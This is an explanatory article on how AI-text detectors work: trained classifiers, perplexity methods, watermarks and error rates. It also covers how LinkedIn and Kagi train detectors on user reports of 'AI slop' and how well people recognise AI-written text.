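# Detecting AI-written posts with classifiers trained on user reports: accuracy, evasion and misuse

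## What is an AI-text detector, and how does it work?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, wrote a given text. Schools, publishers, search engines and social networks use detectors, and companies including Pangram Labs, GPTZero and Originality.ai sell them. Most detectors work from the text alone. They return a score, and whoever runs the detector decides how high it must be for a text to count as machine-written.

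Demand for detectors grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and fluent prose took almost no effort to produce. On social networks, the usual complaint is about AI slop, low-effort AI-generated content that looks polished but has little substance. LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button on 30 July 2026. Some platforms now train their detectors partly on user reports.

### Origin, assistance and quality

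A reader who dismisses a post as "AI" may mean that a model wrote it, that a model helped too much, or simply that it is not worth reading. A detector can at best help determine whether a model wrote the post or helped write it, not whether the post is worth reading.

Text is AI-written if a language model produced most or all of its wording. It is AI-assisted if a person wrote it and a model edited it, or the reverse. A detector that gives only a yes-or-no verdict has no category for AI-assisted text, and Pangram (2025) switched to four categories in version 3.0: fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated.

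Even a graded scale can give the same score to very different kinds of AI editing. *MixDetect* (2026), which presents a system for scoring AI editing word by word, measures scope (how much of the text the model changed) and intensity (how heavily it changed those parts), then multiplies them to get an overall magnitude. Suppose a model completely rewrites a tenth of one essay and lightly polishes every sentence of another. The first has a scope of 0.1 and an intensity of 1, and the second has a scope of 1 and an intensity of 0.1. Both score 0.1 overall, though a teacher might forgive the polish and punish the rewriting. In tests, the overall magnitude rose after further AI editing, fell when people edited AI-written text, and hardly changed when people edited other people's prose.

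Text edited by a model is also harder to recognise. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared human texts with versions that models had edited, using 14 features of style. Those features did not capture some of the most obvious signs of editing. "Notably" appeared 27 times as often in the edited texts as in the human ones, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. A detector that works on the raw words can detect these differences.

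Whether AI wrote a post and whether the post is any good are separate questions. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* makes this point about watermarks, the hidden statistical marks that some models now leave in their text. A worthwhile piece that the model Claude helped to phrase carries the same mark as a generic list of productivity tips that Claude wrote alone. People can also write empty posts without AI. Reports from a button labelled "AI slop" therefore mix users' opinions of a post's quality with their guesses about its origin.

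### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most current detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new items into classes. A classifier gives each text a score, usually from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it.

Thresholds do not carry over from one system to another. In Pangram's version 3 series, a score of 0.25 or less means human and 0.75 or more means AI, with two levels of AI assistance in between. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* used a related classifier, EditLens-Llama, with cut-offs at 0.16 and 0.63. A score of 0.2 would therefore mean "human" in Pangram's product but "edited" in EditLens-Llama.

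Four measures describe how well a detector does. Take 100 posts, of which a language model wrote 20, and an invented detector that flags 22 of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Human-written | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

- The base rate is the share of all posts that are AI-written before any detector runs: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- The true positive rate is the share of AI-written posts that the detector flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
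- The false positive rate is the share of human-written posts that the detector wrongly flags: 4 of 80, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are AI-written: 18 of 22, or 82%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. Here the false positive rate is 5%, but 18% of the flagged posts are human-written. The gap widens as AI-written posts become rarer. If the same detector runs on 1,000 posts of which only 20 are AI-written, it still catches 18, but it also flags 49 of the 980 human posts, and precision drops to 27%. Emi and Spero (2024) made this point about a competitor, Originality.ai, in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9.24% of the human texts in their test, and they argued that most of its flags would be wrong because people still wrote most documents in most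 settings.

Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and the true positive rate, so a detector can look very sensitive merely because its maker set the threshold low. To compare detectors fairly, researchers often fix the false positive rate, commonly at 1%, and measure the share of AI-written texts each detector catches.

The score itself is easy to misread. Raschka (2026), in *Building an AI Text Detector From Scratch*, built a detector with a 0-100 score and warned that the number is the classifier's estimate relative to its training texts. It is not the general probability that a model wrote the text. The base rate is one reason. Developers often train on equal numbers of human and AI texts, which builds in a base rate of one half. If such a classifier gives a well-calibrated score *s*, and the true base rate on a platform is *b*, the probability that the post is AI-written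 is

*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*)).

If 5% of posts on a platform are AI-written, a post that scores 0.9 has about a 32% chance of being one of them, after correcting for that base rate. The correction assumes that posts on the platform otherwise resemble the training texts, which they may not.

### Classifiers trained on texts of known origin

To train a classifier, a developer needs many texts whose origin is certain. OpenAI used such texts to train an early public detector, released on 31 January 2023. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company further trained a language model on pairs of human-written and AI-written text on the same topic. The human-written texts came from sources such as OpenAI's general training data and answers that people had written as demonstrations for an earlier model. Models from OpenAI and other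 organisations produced the AI-written texts by answering the same prompts.

On a "challenge set" of English texts, OpenAI's classifier correctly flagged 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. At those rates, if 20 of every 100 texts were AI-written, it would flag about five of them correctly and about seven human-written texts wrongly. OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, which includes many social media posts, and that it was sometimes extremely confident in wrong answers about text unlike its training data. The company withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy".

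Pangram's published method also uses matched pairs, but changes the scale and the choice of examples. Emi and Spero began with about 28 million human-written documents, all from 2021 or earlier, so that hardly any AI-written text would be mislabeled as human. Business and product reviews made up 15 million of these and books 7 million, while student writing made up only 23,000 and emails 16,000. Their list has no separate category for social media posts.

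Pangram then has a language model write a "synthetic mirror" of the human training texts, matching each one's topic and approximate length. For a restaurant review, the prompt gives the star rating, the name of the business and the word count. For a student essay, the model first proposes a title for the original and then writes a new essay under that title. Some prompts also include the original's opening sentences, which pushes the model towards the human author's style and makes the pair harder to tell apart. Without this matching, the classifier could learn to separate the texts by subject or length rather than by their prose. The developers remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay" for the same reason.

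In Emi and Spero's experiments, the performance of classifiers trained on random pairs levelled off at around 40,000 examples per type of text. Most pairs were so easy that the network had nothing left to learn from them. Even with 100,000 examples per type, accuracy stayed below 98%, which means more than one wrong verdict in every 50 texts.

Pangram's developers got past this with a procedure called hard negative mining. They run the half-trained classifier over the large pool of human texts and collect those it wrongly flags. They generate a mirror for each, add the human texts and their mirrors to the training set, and retrain. They repeat the cycle for as long as the classifier improves. On human texts kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and for encyclopedia articles it fell from 5.34% to 0.05%.

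These are Pangram's own tests, and the texts it held back for them came largely from the same collections as the training texts. Email was a harder test because Pangram left it out of training. Emi and Spero give a false positive rate for email of 0.8% in one place and zero in another. If 0.8% is right, Pangram wrongly flagged this unfamiliar kind of text at forty times its average rate.

Testing a detector on texts similar to those it was trained on can inflate its score. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which teams received a collection of *New York Times* articles and imitations by six language models. The winning team's classifier achieved a perfect F1 score of 1.0000 (F1 combines precision and true positive rate). But the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, so the result is weak evidence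 of how well the classifier would work on a three-sentence post on a social network.

Later versions of Pangram are also trained on the classifier's misses. *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3* (Emi, Spero and Masrour, 2025) describes running a trained classifier over AI-written texts, selecting those with the largest errors, and continuing to train on them together with their human counterparts. By July 2026, *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) had reported a false positive rate of 0.0041%, about one human text in 24,000, and better recognition of documents that mix human and AI writing.

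The finished classifier's decisions are hard to state as a rule. Pangram compares the classifier to a map on which texts in similar styles lie close together, with human and AI writing in different regions. The classifier places a new text on the map and labels it according to the region it falls in. No single habit, such as frequent use of em dashes, determines the label. Longer texts can be placed more precisely, so Pangram sets a minimum word count. The company also concedes that a collection of human writing from before 2022 will become dated as the language changes, and that it will have to adjust its training.

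### Measuring how predictable a text is

An older approach, which researchers call "zero-shot", doesn't use a training set of human and AI texts. It relies on how language models write. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and tends to choose one of the likelier ones. In Pangram's example, "walk" is likely to follow "I'm going to take my dog for a", and "harbinger" is not. Zero-shot methods treat text that keeps to likely tokens as possibly AI-written.

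The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens it is

exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token in view of the tokens before it. Low perplexity means predictable text. The first version of GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", the amount by which perplexity varies across a text.

DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, refined the idea. The method makes small changes to a text, uses a language model to score the original and each altered copy, and compares the log-probabilities:

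log *p*(original) − average log *p*(altered copies).

*Sem-Detect* (2026) explains that changing a few words of AI-written text tends to make it less probable to the model that wrote it, because the original sits near a local peak in probability. Changes to human text show no such regular drop, so a large drop points to AI. This method, DetectGPT, is slow because every text needs many altered copies. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) used ten per survey answer, and Emi and Spero used 100. Its successor, Fast-DetectGPT, reaches similar accuracy with much less computation. Binoculars (2024) scores a text by contrasting the estimates of two related language models.

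Raidar, also from 2024, has a language model paraphrase the text and counts how many characters change. The model tends to leave AI-written text nearly intact and to change human text more. Roy and colleagues used a version of this method as the baseline for their contest, and its F1 score was 0.53 with one way of setting the threshold and 0.85 with another. Even methods that need no training need some labelled texts in practice, because, as *C-ReD* (2026) notes, their users have to calibrate the scores.

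Predictability is an imperfect sign of machine authorship. Perplexity detectors have flagged the Declaration of Independence as AI-written because it appears many times in language models' training data, which makes it highly predictable to them. They can also flag formulaic human prose because it is predictable. A writer can raise the perplexity of AI-written text by swapping in rarer synonyms. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) reports that perplexity-based methods often worked well on older generators, but that modern models write fluent, low-perplexity text whose statistical traces shift with the generator's settings. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell substantially when the subject matter or generator settings changed, or when someone rewrote the text to escape detection.

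The earlier detectors have a mixed record, though Pangram, which sells a rival product, calls them "abject and public failures". The research group Epoch AI says the current GPTZero still relies on perplexity and burstiness, and in its tests of the June 2026 versions, GPTZero performed almost as well as Pangram. Predictability evidently remains useful in a well-tuned product, even if the simple detectors of 2023 deserved their bad reputation.

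### Asking a chatbot

Anyone can paste a post into a general chatbot and ask whether AI wrote it. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* compares a formal version of this method with other detectors. The researchers gave each survey answer to gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, asked whether the text was AI-generated, and used a program to extract the label from the reply.

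Asking a chatbot whether a post is AI-written is likely to give poor results. A chatbot has no record of what it has written for other people, so it can only guess when asked "did you write this?" It has not been trained on labelled pairs, and it may judge AI style by the output of older models or by popular lists of giveaways. A yes or no answer also gives the operator no threshold to adjust, so if the chatbot flags too many human writers, the operator can only reword the question and test again. The chatbot's explanation is also generated text, and may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

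Chatbots' weakness at this task probably comes more from a lack of training for it than from the models themselves. In a contest run by Roy and colleagues, one team further trained general models, including GPT-4o-mini, on the labelled news texts, and did well at telling human writing from AI writing. But that training turns a chatbot into a classifier like the ones OpenAI and Pangram built.

### Watermarks

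Watermarking needs the cooperation of the company that runs the generator. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that when a model could continue a sentence equally well with "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally settles the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. The text reads the same, but someone who holds the key can later recompute the choices and check whether the words match them more often than expected by chance. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

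John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a different scheme in 2023. It marks part of the vocabulary as "green" and nudges the model towards green tokens, which the detector then counts. If half of all tokens are green, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, give or take seven. It would contain 130 or more by chance about once in 100,000 times. The same proportion in a 20-token comment is 13 green tokens. Chance produces at least that many about 13% of the time, so watermark detection is weak on short posts.

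A watermark is also weak where the model had little choice of words. The title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* can be finished correctly in only one way, and a model that only corrects someone's punctuation picks almost none of the words. A watermark can't show how much the model helped, either. Anthropic states that it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the watermark even when a person wrote the original.

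For years watermarks were mostly a proposal. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a 2025 study that tested several popular commercial models and found no strong evidence of watermarks. That changed with the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, with a transition period for older systems. Anthropic now watermarks text from its current models worldwide. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the accompanying code of practice exempts text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. It also accepts that free-form text cannot carry metadata, which can record the origin of an image or a PDF. A short post may therefore have no mark at all.

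According to OpenAI's figures, its text watermark detector catches about 80% of longer passages (200 tokens) when set to a target false positive rate of 1%, and 17% once someone has changed a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

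Social networks also have difficulty getting access to watermark detectors. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and for selected businesses that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic does not name social networks among them, and OpenAI is also starting with researchers. Even with access, a platform could not use Claude's detector to identify text from another company's model, because each provider has its own key, and some downloadable models add no watermark. A missing watermark is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the post. Platforms still depend mainly on classifiers to identify AI-written posts.

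## How does a platform train a classifier on its users' reports?

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, built its system in two stages. In May 2026 it described training models on posts that its editors had labelled. On 30 July it added the "Seems like AI slop" button to collect ordinary members' opinions as well.

LinkedIn uses its classifier to find posts that have nothing to offer, and it does not object to a good post that AI helped to write. The detectors that Pangram and GPTZero sell instead estimate whether a model produced the wording.

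### Editors' labels

According to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop — and AI Comments*, editors and content managers labelled thousands of posts as generic or original, following detailed definitions of low-quality and high-quality content. Several people usually reviewed each post to keep the labels consistent. LinkedIn then trained machine learning models on these examples to sort posts no editor had read.

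Such labels are less certain than the ones in Pangram's training set. Pangram knows that a person wrote a restaurant review in 2015 and that a model wrote its synthetic mirror, but nobody can look up whether a post about leadership is generic, so the closest thing to a right answer is agreement among editors. If each editor misjudged one post in ten, and their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be wrong about 2.8% of the time. Real editors' mistakes overlap, because they work from the same definitions and often have similar backgrounds. CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026) reported in October that former journalists and social media experts made up most of the team that helps train the model. They may all dislike posts that a sales manager finds useful.

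A platform can use evidence of how its members behave, which is unavailable to a detector that works from the text alone. LinkedIn's engineers and editors looked for "patterns in how members engage", according to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*, and also targeted stock constructions such as "it's not X, it's Y". For comments, LinkedIn was building classifiers that consider how fast and how often an account comments as well as what it writes. Someone who uses an automated commenting tool may post far more than a person could type.

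The company had combined editors' work with members' behaviour before. *LinkedIn Post Embeddings* (2024) describes a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts on similar subjects get similar lists. Part of its training data came from LinkedIn's editors, who had spent a few years grouping posts by news story. The paper calls these groups "golden data". Another part came from hashtags, which members supply for nothing but often choose carelessly. The engineers therefore kept only posts with fewer than three hashtags, and only where followers of a hashtag engaged with the post unusually often. They measured this with pointwise mutual information,

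PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))],

which is zero when two things occur together as often as chance would produce, and rises when they coincide more often. The cut-off was 0.7, or about twice as often as chance if the logarithm is natural. Slop reports present a similar problem, with a small set of careful labels from editors and a much larger set of careless ones from members. The paper predates the button by two years, however, and is no evidence that LinkedIn filters reports in this way.

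When the classifier flags a post, LinkedIn down-ranks it instead of deleting it. Laura Lorenzetti, a vice president and executive editor at LinkedIn, told Entrepreneur that such posts would often go no further than the author's direct connections. Engadget reported that followers could still see them too. If so, the penalty is much smaller for an author with half a million followers, who can still reach a large audience, than for a newcomer with 80 connections, who depends on recommendations to reach anyone else.

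Lorenzetti expected the full effect to take several months. LinkedIn claimed 94% accuracy in early tests, though The Next Web noted that the company gave no data on false positives.

### What LinkedIn means by slop

Sam Corrao Clannon, who leads LinkedIn's work on creator products, gave the company's internal definition in August. Social Media Today quotes it as "content that is potentially sophisticated or polished in its presentation, but lacks substance". Such a post has no particular experience, perspective or insight behind it, and its author wants attention without effort.

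A post can meet that definition without involving AI, and Corrao Clannon said that members who use AI to refine their language are not the target. Lorenzetti made the same point in May. Social Media Today quoted her as saying "It's ok to use AI to help you write", provided that posts and comments represent the author's own voice and perspectives. The button's label is less precise than the definition, so members can still click it to complain only about the use of AI.

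LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, gave two reasons for asking members to report slop. The first was that "AI and slop are not the same thing", as Tubefilter's *40% of LinkedIn posts are AI slop* (2026) quotes him. He said many people refine their thoughts with AI and would want to know when the result sounds inauthentic. The second was that he wanted this feedback to come from real people, and not only from an AI detector that might "get it wrong". *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes his launch post, which said, "Slop is hard to define and the definition changes". A fixed set of editors' labels from May would gradually go out of date, and a steady supply of reports could help LinkedIn notice when members tire of a new formula.

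LinkedIn changed its own writing tools at the same time. It had offered AI writing features since 2023, and from 2024 its "Enhance your post" tool could write a polished draft. In July it replaced that tool with one that proofreads a post without changing the author's voice.

### What one click does

LinkedIn's button is in the three-dot menu at the top right of a post, where members already go to report or comment on it. Its icon is a diamond with an exclamation point. Audrey Davis, LinkedIn's director of product design and creative systems, explained in Fast Company Middle East's *LinkedIn’s new anti-slop button is coming to every platform* that the designers avoided the flag icon because it stands for a formal report. LinkedIn also planned to extend the button to comments, according to SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting ‘AI slop’ after previously encouraging it* (2026).

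A person who clicks the option is likely to see less from that author in their own feed, but the post stays up. Corrao Clannon told Social Media Today that the option is not "a reporting path for policy violations".

LinkedIn has been less consistent about how a click affects the post's reach. In early August a spokesperson said that posts flagged with the button would lose algorithmic reach, much as they do when someone responds "not interested" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *What happens if your LinkedIn post gets tagged as AI slop*). Later that month Srinivasan said that no single piece of feedback determines how far a post travels. He said LinkedIn looks at many signals together and has safeguards against the use of feedback to target members unfairly. Both statements can be true if one click lowers a post's ranking slightly and many clicks lower it a lot. Social Media Today took the later statement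 to mean that a post's overall performance would not suffer unless many members reported it. That is probably the better guide, since it rests on fuller explanations from the people who run the product, but it doesn't specify whether "many" means ten reports or a thousand.

Reports can also affect posts that nobody has reported. Srinivasan said that the button "lets us tune our models", and LinkedIn introduced new classifiers alongside it to keep slop and other low-quality content out of recommendations. If members report thousands of posts with the same structure, a classifier trained on those reports may flag the next such post before any member has seen it, and its author would lose reach.

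"Tune" could mean that LinkedIn uses the reports as training labels. It could also mean that LinkedIn uses them to choose which posts its editors label next, in which case the editors would still make the final judgement. Or LinkedIn could leave the classifier unchanged and adjust its threshold until enough of the heavily reported posts score above it. A careless click does the most damage in the first case. Engadget's *LinkedIn says its AI slop button is working* called the company "cagey" about how it uses the reports.

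Authors get a notice that other members do not see. At launch, Srinivasan said LinkedIn planned to test this, and by late August the company was introducing it as a message in Post Analytics, the page where authors see how a post has performed. TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* reported that the message appears once a post has drawn enough feedback from the community.

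Authors can learn from the notice that readers found a post sloppy, but not why. LinkedIn gives some prominent members more help through a creator management team, which advises executives and subject experts. Some of them come to the team after an AI-written post has done badly. Dan Roth, LinkedIn's editor-in-chief, told CNN that the best response is to hand the post back and ask whether the author enjoyed reading it.

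### The 40% fall in views

According to Srinivasan, over a million people used the button in its first two weeks. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026) also gives the figure as a number of people, while Engadget and CNN give it as a number of clicks. If a million different people used the button, the number of reports could be considerably higher. Even then, fewer than one in a thousand of LinkedIn's more than 1.3 billion registered users had clicked it. The share of active members would be larger, because many registered users rarely visit.

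Srinivasan also announced that members were seeing 40% fewer views of "what we classify as AI slop" than a few weeks earlier. The number is a total over all the posts that LinkedIn's own classifier puts in that category. It can be written as

*C* = *r* × *S* + *F*,

where *C* is the number of views LinkedIn counts, *S* is the number of views that all slop really gets, *r* is the share of those views that falls on posts the classifier recognises, and *F* is the number of views of decent posts that it wrongly classes as slop. LinkedIn reported a fall in *C*. Members care about *S*.

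Suppose slop gets 100,000 views in a week and the classifier recognises the posts behind 80,000 of them, with no false positives. A month later, slop still gets 100,000 views a week, but authors have changed their style and the classifier recognises the posts behind only 48,000. The count has fallen by 40% with no change in how much slop members see. If LinkedIn instead improved its classifier during those weeks, raising *r*, the real fall in views could exceed 40%. Editors could estimate *S* directly by labelling a random sample of the posts that members saw, regardless of how the classifier had labelled them.

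The cause of the fall is also uncertain. Engadget took the figure to suggest that the reporting tool was having some effect. CNN credited improvements to LinkedIn's detection systems, and TechRadar reported that Srinivasan had credited both. LinkedIn had also just removed its AI drafting tool, which could have reduced the supply of slop, and the measures announced in May were still taking effect. Without a control group of members whose feeds didn't change, nobody outside the company can separate these causes. The down-ranking probably had some effect, since it is designed to reduce views of the posts that the classifier flags.

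Some outlets reported the drop in total views as a penalty on each post. Blake (2026) wrote in *LinkedIn AI Slop Flag Cuts Post Reach by 40%* that user reports were cutting views on flagged posts by roughly 40%, and TweakTown made a similar claim. Srinivasan's statement does not support this. Suppose ten people each write one slop post, and all ten posts get the same number of views. If four of those people stop posting, total views fall by 40%, but the other six posts lose none. Down-ranking also cuts views by a different percentage for each post. A post that would have reached 50,000 strangers may lose nearly its whole audience when LinkedIn shows it only to the author's connections, while a post that only colleagues would have read loses almost none.

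Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports an outside count by GPTZero, which analysed posts that users of its browser extension had seen. The AI-written share of those on LinkedIn rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July. This rise casts some doubt on the early effect of the May measures, but it provides little evidence about the button, which arrived at the very end of July.

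Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, reported that the average share of posts GPTZero flagged as AI-written across LinkedIn, Facebook, X, YouTube and Reddit reached 19% by July and then settled between 18% and 19%. The February average of 10% covered only LinkedIn, X and Reddit, so part of the increase may come from the choice of networks. A steady share after July is compatible with LinkedIn's claim, because LinkedIn counts views of slop, while GPTZero counts all AI-written posts, whatever their quality. TechSpot's *People have clicked the "Seems like AI slop" button on LinkedIn* (2026) pointed out that LinkedIn had not said whether the total volume of AI content was falling.

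### Kagi's SlopStop

Kagi, a subscription search engine, began collecting reports in November 2025. Users click a shield icon beside a search result and choose to report it as AI-generated. A review team then checks the report. According to Kagi's *Introducing SlopStop* (2025), the company verifies reports with its own signals before it acts.

Kagi's reviewers first decide whether AI generated the reported page, whereas LinkedIn starts by judging quality. If AI did generate it, Kagi marks the page but doesn't down-rank it for that alone. Kagi down-ranks a web domain only if it is mostly AI-generated, typically more than 80% of its pages, according to the help page *SlopStop*. It assesses subdomains separately, so an AI-written blog on one subdomain need not lower the ranking of the same company's shop on another. Kagi is stricter with images and videos, and down-ranks each one that it confirms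 is AI-generated.

Judging domains as a whole protects a site that publishes one AI-written page among many written by people. It also gives Kagi's reviewers more evidence than one short text would, because they can look at the rest of the site. LinkedIn could similarly consider an author's earlier posts, but a person's output is more mixed than a content farm's, and members would reasonably object if their old posts counted against new ones.

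Kagi usually completes a review within a week. Several reports about one domain speed up the review but do not replace it. The person who reported a page can follow its status, which ends as "AI slop" or "Not AI slop". Any user can also report that a flagged result is *not* slop. Kagi then reviews it again and, if it agrees, removes the flag and adjusts the ranking.

Kagi adds confirmed reports to a dataset of AI-slop domains and has said it will train its own detector on them. Rejected reports could be just as useful, because they identify pages that at least one user thought were AI-written but reviewers judged were not. Pangram's developers trained their classifier on similar examples, adding human texts that a half-trained version had wrongly flagged.

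Reviewed labels can still be wrong. Kagi's reviewers rely partly on an in-house detection tool, and if it misses some kinds of AI-written page, those pages may pass review and enter the dataset labeled as human. A detector trained on the dataset would then tend to miss the same kinds of page.

Having a person review every report, as Kagi does, would be expensive at LinkedIn's scale. If LinkedIn received a million reports in two weeks and reviewers spent one minute on each, the work would take almost 16,700 hours. Finishing it in the same two weeks would take about 208 people working 40 hours a week. LinkedIn could reduce the work by reviewing each post once, however many members had reported it, or by checking only a sample.

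### The training loop

Despite these differences, platforms that learn from reports all go through the same cycle. They collect reports, decide how much weight to give them, train a classifier, act on its flags and then collect reports on the posts people see next. The figures below are invented because LinkedIn does not disclose its own.

A raw count of reports partly measures popularity. Suppose each viewer of a slop post has a 0.1% chance of reporting it. After *n* views, the chance that at least one person has done so is

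1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

If each viewer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a post, the chance of at least one report is about 10% for a post with 100 views and over 99% for one with 5,000. A classifier trained to tell reported posts from unreported ones might therefore learn what popular posts look like. Dividing reports by views helps, because 50 reports from 500 viewers are much stronger evidence than 50 from 100,000. The platform also has to avoid treating a lack of reports as approval, because most people who scroll past a bad post don't report it.

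The platform then decides how far to trust each label. In training, the classifier's settings change so as to reduce a total penalty, which a developer can write as

*L* = Σ *w*ᵢ × ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢ is a post, *y*ᵢ is its label (1 for slop, 0 for not), *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the classifier's score, and ℓ is the penalty for a score far from the label. The weight *w*ᵢ sets how much that example matters. A developer might give a weight of 1 to a label that several editors agreed on, and a weight of 0.05 to a single member's report.

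Even that small weight can be too large. Reports on a million different posts would together count as much as 50,000 editors' labels. If the editors had labelled 5,000 posts, the reports would outweigh their labels ten to one. The platform can lower the weight further, require several reports before a post enters the training set, or send reported posts to editors and train only on the editors' labels.

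Before releasing the new version, developers can test it on editor-labelled posts that they kept out of training. If it matches the editors' labels less often than the old version did, it may have learned from the reports to detect something other than slop, such as topics that members dislike. The editors' standard may also be outdated, so someone has to read the posts where the labels differ.

Once the classifier is running, its decisions affect which posts users report. Down-ranked posts reach few strangers, so they attract few reports. If the platform treated the lack of reports as a sign of quality, the next version would learn to pass posts that this one had correctly flagged. When the classifier wrongly flags a post, the readers who might have valued it never see it, so the data contains nothing to correct the mistake. A platform can limit both effects by letting a small random share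 of flagged posts circulate normally and comparing how readers respond. The drawback is that some members see slop that the classifier had already caught.

Authors also respond to the button. O'Sullivan's guide to avoiding it appeared within a week of the button's launch. The guide advised members to write in their own voice first and keep AI for editing, which is what LinkedIn wants. It also advised them to drop stock openers and use fewer bullet points and em dashes, which they can do without adding any ideas to the post.

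## How reliable are the labels that users give?

A classifier trained on user reports relies on users to recognise AI slop. Most ordinary readers do little better than chance at telling whether AI wrote a text, though some people who use chatbots a lot are very good at it. Readers also tend to make the same mistakes, which harms a classifier more than random errors do.

### How well people recognise AI-written text

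*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind that appear on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written the text 50% to 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Those who earned a bonus for correct answers scored 51.6%, and those who got immediate feedback scored 51.2%. The AI-written texts came from models older than ChatGPT.

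Most readers still find it hard to tell AI-written text from human-written text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only two of 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above chance. That count understates readers' ability a little, because many of the studies had fewer than 25 readers, and an average of 60% among 20 readers would not count as clearly above chance. Larger studies give mixed results. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected almost 8,000 usable judgements of 500 texts from 214 people, who were right about 59% of the time. Two automated detectors scored 88% on the same collection. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people could not reliably tell AI-written news from human-written news.

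The test closest to LinkedIn's button is reported in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma3:4b, rework six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 using four prompts. Each of 214 LinkedIn users judged one original and three reworked posts. They were right 49.1% of the time, wrong 37.7%, and answered "don't know" for the rest. The reworked posts were probably harder to recognise than posts that a model had written from scratch.

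Participants had some ability to detect AI changes, although the overall score does not show it. They suspected AI in 43% of the posts it had reworked (276 of 642), about twice the rate for the originals (22%, or 48 of 214). A reader's suspicion is still weak evidence in a feed where AI-assisted posts are rare. If AI had reworked 10% of posts and readers judged them at these rates, only about 18% of the posts they suspected would be AI-assisted.

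Experience with chatbots makes a large difference to how well people recognise AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge whether English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were AI-written, as half of them were. Four annotators who did not use language models for writing identified 57% of the AI-written articles in the first batch of 60, but also labelled just over half of the human-written ones as AI. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing was wrong on one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI-written ones had been paraphrased or came from a model instructed to avoid known giveaways. The inexperienced annotators were nearly as confident as the experienced ones, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average.

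Russell and colleagues' expert group had only five people, four of whom were recruited because their backgrounds resembled that of a first annotator with an almost perfect score. The experts read whole articles and wrote a paragraph to justify each verdict, while someone scrolling through LinkedIn may look at a post for a few seconds. The researchers make no claim about social media posts.

Even trained readers may be unable to tell whether a short post is AI-written. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reported an average accuracy of 87.6% for 19 annotators with a background in language technology, working in nine languages. Most of their tasks presented two texts side by side and asked which one a person had written, which is easier than judging a post alone. Only one annotator judged the 900 Arabic tweets, which were shown singly, and was right 50.1%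 of the time. The tweets' short length and four dialects probably made the task harder.

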